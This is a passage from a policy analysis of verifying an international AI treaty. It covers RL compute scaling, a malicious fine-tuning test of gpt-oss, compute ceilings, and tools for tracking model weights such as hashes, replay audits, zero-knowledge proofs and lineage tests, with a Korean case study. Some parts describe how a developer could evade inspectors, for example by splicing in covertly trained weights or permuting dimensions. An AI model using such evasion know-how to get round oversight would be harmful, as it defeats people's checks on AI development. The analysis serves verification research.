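Ord argues that post-training, at least through RL, cannot keep improving a model indefinitely, even if the early gains are large. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's score on AIME against RL compute and against inference compute. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take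 about 10,000 times more RL compute.

By the same reasoning, he estimates that matching the jump from one generation of GPT to the next would take about a million times more RL. Developers could afford the first increases because they started with so little RL. Once RL makes up half of a training run, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

Ord also argues that much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to reason for longer, which takes more compute each time the model runs. If so, a treaty could partly contain an illegally trained model by controlling the chips that run it.

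Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions both halves of the argument. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and a slope read from so few points is weak evidence. The slope also depends on the RL algorithm. In one comparison at much smaller scales, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of running models at a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. But heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, it adds, so part of that fall may not be real.

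The reply weakens Ord's number more than his general point. Developers are still pursuing larger base models. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. But the early part of the curve matters most for a treaty, and R1-Zero's gain came from that part.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Scores in mathematics and programming only indirectly measure what a treaty is meant to prevent. OpenAI ran a more direct test in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120B. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, using RL with web browsing to improve its performance on tasks related to biological threats and training it on hacking challenges to improve its cyber skills.

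The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is reassuring only about one model at one time. OpenAI had the skill and the chips to do the training well, so a less able group would probably have achieved less. But gpt-oss had already been through OpenAI's own RL, which left less for further training to add, and o3 is now an old model. Open-weight models have since improved. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. A treaty signed now would start with much stronger public weights than the ones OpenAI tested, so a modifier would need to add less capability.

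### How a fixed ceiling weakens

As training methods improve, a fixed compute ceiling allows more capability every year. If the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite continues, then after five years 10^23 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is more compute than Cursor added to make Composer 2. That trend describes training in general, and RL methods may improve faster because they are still new.

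The EU's fraction has the same weakness, because a third of an old model's compute also buys more each year.

If governments divided the ceiling by three each year to keep pace, it would fall from 10^23 to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP in five years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about seven hours, so the ceiling would apply to the small clusters that the draft deliberately leaves alone. That strengthens the draft's case for restricting research as well as training.

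### Counting more than one run

One remedy is to count the compute used to train a model's ancestors toward its total. Composer 2.5's total would then be 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, including the training of Kimi K2. Splitting a large run into several small ones would not lower the total.

The rule needs an exception for existing models. Training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the draft's total training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so counting that original training would forbid even the smallest change to the model. A treaty could instead count only the training added after it came into force, and cap the running total at 10^23 FLOP.

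Distillation is harder to account for. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its data. If so, s1's total would include all the compute Google used to train Gemini, and the same might be true of any model trained on web pages that Gemini helped write. If not, developers could still use distillation, the cheapest way to add capability, without counting the larger model's compute.

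*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies log all the compute they use and sort it by purpose instead of by model. "Capabilities" compute includes training, experiments with algorithms and data, data generation, and any internal inference that supports these. Each company publishes the share of compute that goes to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. In the paper's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

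Pre-training, fine-tuning and RL all fall into the same category here, so nobody has to tell them apart. The log also records whether customers' conversations are used for training, and it covers the experiments that limits on single runs miss. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up only 10% to 23% of research compute spending at the three companies they studied.

The difficult distinction is now between research that makes models more capable and research that does not. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition, and recommend counting work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities. They think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

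That may be good enough to slow a large company down, but it would not enforce a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. If the 6% is a share of all compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents would have 60,000 chips in that share, which could reach the ceiling in about half an hour. The plan also depends on companies keeping logs, so it would not cover a small group that has downloaded the weights and bought its own chips.

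## Whether inspectors must also track model weights

Chip readings and company logs record training while it happens. The trained model is a file that can outlast the run by years, and its owner can copy it to a disk and load it on chips elsewhere. A treaty could regulate only training, or it could also require inspectors to track these files.

### The case for covering weights

The draft treaty allows larger training runs when they start from random weights than when they start from an older model's weights, so a developer has a reason to start from an old model and claim to have started from scratch. To catch this, inspectors need the model's lineage, the record of which earlier weights it was trained from. They also need that record to enforce any rule that adds up successive runs on the same model.

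Weights also matter after training ends. Suppose a hidden site with 1,000 H100 chips trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, which takes twelve days at the speed the draft assumes. If inspectors don't find the site by then, they have missed the run. The owner can then move the weights to a declared data centre, where serving the model to customers looks like any other inference. A company could do the same with a model it secretly trained before the treaty, or with one it stole. If running an unapproved model were itself a violation, inspectors could catch the owner for as long as the model stayed in use.

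*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that checking a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert development. Its design therefore collects evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model.

### The case against

A laboratory spends its whole training budget to produce a model's weights, and a competitor with a copy can skip the training. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors work at the same sites and can request checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. An American company might therefore have to show its unreleased model to Chinese officials, or a Chinese company might have to show its model to American officials. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own agreement. Baker, Kulp and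 colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power, which is partly why they would limit it to large-scale computing.

Inspectors could not keep a useful register of copies of public weights, because nobody knows who has downloaded them and running them doesn't take a large site. The sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored have enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3, or even the larger Kimi K2.5, at 8 bits per weight.

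Negotiators could spare inspectors from tracing a model's lineage by applying one compute limit to every training run, whatever weights it starts from. With a limit of 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would only have to measure the size of each run. This would ban new models between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, which the draft allows under supervision. It would also not address models trained in secret, or several small runs on the same weights.

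These are strong objections to tracking every copy of every model, but much weaker objections to a narrower rule requiring operators of large declared data centres to show which weights they train and run there.

### Checkpoints and commitments

Inspectors learn the most when developers hand over checkpoints. They can test what the model can do, compare it with older models and look at how it developed. A model with random weights predicts text no better than chance, so the first checkpoint of a run that began from scratch is easy to recognise. But handing over a checkpoint also gives inspectors the model's weights, which the developer wants to keep secret.

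A cryptographic commitment reveals much less. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the weights or find another file that produces it. The developer gives inspectors one hash before the run and another after it, and keeps the files. If a dispute arises, the developer has to produce files that match the hashes. One of the sample rules in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would require hashes of all checkpoints, and of the training data used between them, to be filed with at least one independent body.

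A hash records which file a developer had on a given date, but not how the developer made it. A company could take DeepSeek-V3, train it further in secret and submit a hash of the result as a new model, and the hash would be valid. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *REPLAYAUDIT* that a valid hash in a fine-tuning record does not certify the history before a checkpoint. Inspectors therefore need some way to check the steps between one hashed checkpoint and the next.

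### Re-running samples of a fine-tuning job

Computer scientists have built such checks for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and want to know that it did the work. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues describe a system called AFTUNE, which works as follows:

1. The cloud company publishes a hash of the base model. The customer supplies the training data and settings.
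2. During training, the software divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After training, the customer picks some of the blocks to check. The company could not have known which ones.
4. A secure enclave, a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner, recomputes those blocks and reports whether the results match within rounding error.

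The customer never sees the weights. Recording increased the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%, depending on block size, and required 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

The chance of catching a fraud depends on how many blocks it spoils. For a job of 1,000 blocks, random checks would succeed this often:

| False blocks | Checking 10 blocks | Checking 100 blocks |
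|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% |

The obvious way to cheat under a treaty would be to declare a small fine-tuning job, train the model much further on hidden chips, and insert the result partway through the record. Every step before and after the insertion would be genuine. If the blocks divide the model into ten groups of layers, only ten of the 1,000 blocks would fail, and a 1% check would usually miss them. Jin and colleagues suggest checking one group of layers at every step as a better defence against a substituted model. In this example, that means checking a tenth of the blocks, and it would catch any insertion that changed all the layers.

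Xia and colleagues' system uses the training record to choose which training steps to check. It ranks steps by sudden changes in the model's error and by the size of each update, then checks more of the unusual ones. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, it ranked 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate among the most unusual, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the provider had skipped the update. An inserted model should show up as an enormous update. To hide it, the operator could spread it over many steps, but would then spoil more blocks. The system needs no enclave, but the auditor must see the model, the checkpoints and the data.

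Trust is probably a bigger obstacle than computation. Re-running 1% of a job of 10^23 FLOP takes 10^21 FLOP, about 17 hours on sixteen H100s at the draft treaty's assumed speed, though the enclaves in AFTUNE run on ordinary processors and would be much slower. A customer may accept an enclave from a commercial chipmaker, but according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, rival states are unlikely to rely on such vendors to keep out foreign governments, or their own.

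Reinforcement learning is also a problem for both systems, because they assume that the customer supplies the training data, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of it. Auditors would also have to replay the inference that produced this data. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding errors in replayed inference were too large for a meaningful guarantee. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the errors by three to four orders of magnitude, but inference at that precision takes more compute.

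### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs. A developer could use one to prove that declared training steps turned the weights matching one hash into the weights matching another, without showing inspectors either set of weights or requiring anyone to trust an enclave.

Such proofs are slow to produce. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove the inference of a single token by a model with 13 billion parameters. For training, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds and checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. These times apply only to low-rank adaptation, not to full fine-tuning. If each step covers one sequence of 2,048 tokens, a single prover would need 95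 to 176 days for a billion tokens. The paper is an uneven source, with long passages on Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with its subject.

Inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample of steps. This would greatly reduce the computation needed, and the odds of missing a fraud would be the same as in any other spot check.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a more ambitious scheme. A proof at initialisation would establish where a run began, and later proofs would cover steps during the run and compliance with set limits. Inspectors need to know where a run began to tell a new model from a modified one. The researchers estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, and would add less than 10% to the cost of training, but they also list thirteen unsolved problems. The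 design is for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 use only a fraction of theirs.

### Lists of approved weights

Inspectors could control which models run instead of reconstructing a model's past. Each developer would submit a model for approval, perhaps after safety tests, and inspectors would add the hash of its weights to a list. Monitored chips could then load only weights whose hashes are on the list.

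The list has to name approved models. A list of forbidden models would be useless, because changing one weight gives a file a new hash that no longer matches the list. With a list of approved models, any file whose hash isn't listed counts as a violation until its owner explains it.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes enforcing such a list by recording network traffic. Devices on the network cables hash everything that passes, and both sides store the hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the original data. Two sets of computers, one trusted by each side, re-run the request with the declared model, compare the result with the record and release only a verdict. If other weights produced the output, it should not match. Missing data counts as a failure, but a mismatch leads to an investigation because it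 might be a technical fault. The design is a working draft, with a target cost of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would record traffic at the boundary of a data centre. The device would make it hard to move the results of a secret training run out unrecorded, since a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but it would not directly prevent the run itself. It covers only the site where it is installed, and the paper excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

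An approved list works well alongside proofs of compartmentalization, which also start from committed weights. It would apply to models trained earlier or elsewhere as soon as someone tried to run them in a monitored data centre, but not to models run on unmonitored hardware, such as sixteen chips in an office.

### South Korea's dispute over training from scratch

South Korea has already had to judge whether companies trained their models from scratch. Its government supports several teams in a competition to build a national AI model and requires each team to start from newly initialised weights.

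On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who heads the start-up Sionic AI, accused a competitor, Upstage, of breaking that condition. Ko claimed that its Solar Open 100B was a modified version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko based the claim on a lineage test, which compares two models to judge whether one descends from the other. The test compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals inside each layer, and found a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. KoreaTechDesk gives the figure as 96.8%.

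The next day, Upstage showed training logs and checkpoints at a public session for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, said LayerNorm weights made up about 0.0004% of the model and look alike even in unrelated models. Kim also said that only 41% of Solar's 196,000 tokens appeared in the other model's vocabulary, whereas related models generally share more than 70%.

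Kim was right about the statistic. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and cluster around a common value, which pushes cosine similarity up whatever the pattern. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) run in opposite directions, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, and gives −1. When Sionic AI repeated its analysis this way, the supposed match disappeared. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* includes these comparisons:

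| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar was no closer to GLM than Microsoft's unrelated Phi model was. Sionic AI revised its conclusion but added that one cannot tell from LayerNorm weights alone whether one model derives from another.

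The Ministry of Science and ICT announced its decision on 15 January. Ten outside specialists had examined the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry said every team except Naver Cloud had designed its model and trained the weights itself. Upstage passed, although the ministry said experts considered its incomplete citation of other work an ethical shortcoming.

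Naver Cloud was disqualified for using the weights of an existing open model, unchanged, in the encoders that process video and audio. Establishing this required no statistics because Naver's own technical report stated it. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, a translation of the ministry's briefing, records that Naver explained after the evaluation closed that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. Naver accepted the decision, and the ministry promised that later rounds would score how much of the training a team had done itself.

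Upstage also survived the second evaluation in August (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026).

The ministry had an easier job than treaty inspectors would. The teams wanted government support, so they had good reason to open their records, and the one violation the ministry found was in the violator's own report. If a team were determined to lie, inspectors would need to check its logs and checkpoints with the kind of replay described above. Treaty negotiators would also face the question raised by Naver's case of how much old material a new model may contain. The draft classifies any training on a pre-treaty AI as post-training, but does not specify whether a new language model with an old video encoder attached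 is a pre-treaty AI.

### How far lineage tests can go

The Korean case shows how easily a lineage test can produce a false accusation if nobody first measures how similar unrelated models are. A false accusation between governments could do serious damage before anyone corrected it.

A better test, the correlation between two models' LayerNorm values, recognised INTELLECT-3 as the one true descendant in Sionic's comparison. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of these values in its first three layers, but by so little that the correlation stayed near 1. One pair of models is too few to estimate an error rate, and descendants are easier to recognise after light fine-tuning. Cursor put about three times the original compute into Composer 2, and the INTELLECT-3 result does not show whether the correlation would stay high after that much training.

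A cheat could also defeat this comparison without any training. Reordering a model's internal dimensions consistently throughout the file doesn't change its output, but it puts the LayerNorm values in a different order, so the correlation drops to about zero. Sionic AI recommends two more elaborate methods. HuRef relies on the directions of a model's weight vectors, which tend to change little during fine-tuning. REEF gives both models the same inputs and compares their internal activity. Both methods require access to the suspect model's internals.

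No comparison of weights can detect distillation. If a developer starts from random weights and trains on another model's answers, the result is a new model by lineage, even if most of its ability came from the other model.

### Weights that nobody declares

Commitments, replays and proofs all depend on an operator declaring a model and a run. They can expose a false declaration, but they cannot detect a model that its owner never mentions. Baker and colleagues divide the problem the same way, into verifying that declared uses of chips are what the operator says and verifying that there are no undeclared uses.

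For the second task, Baker and colleagues rely on accounting for every known data centre, searching for hidden ones, and using whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would have used 1,000 chips for about four days, and a handful of people could keep a project of that size secret.

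Lineage tests could help indicate which model a suspect file came from, once inspectors have obtained the file, perhaps from a raid or a defector. If the owner sells access to the model, inspectors can also study its answers, or hope for a slip like the one that exposed the base model of Composer 2. Inspectors have nothing to examine if the model is hidden and used only in private, so they would have to find the chips or someone willing to talk.
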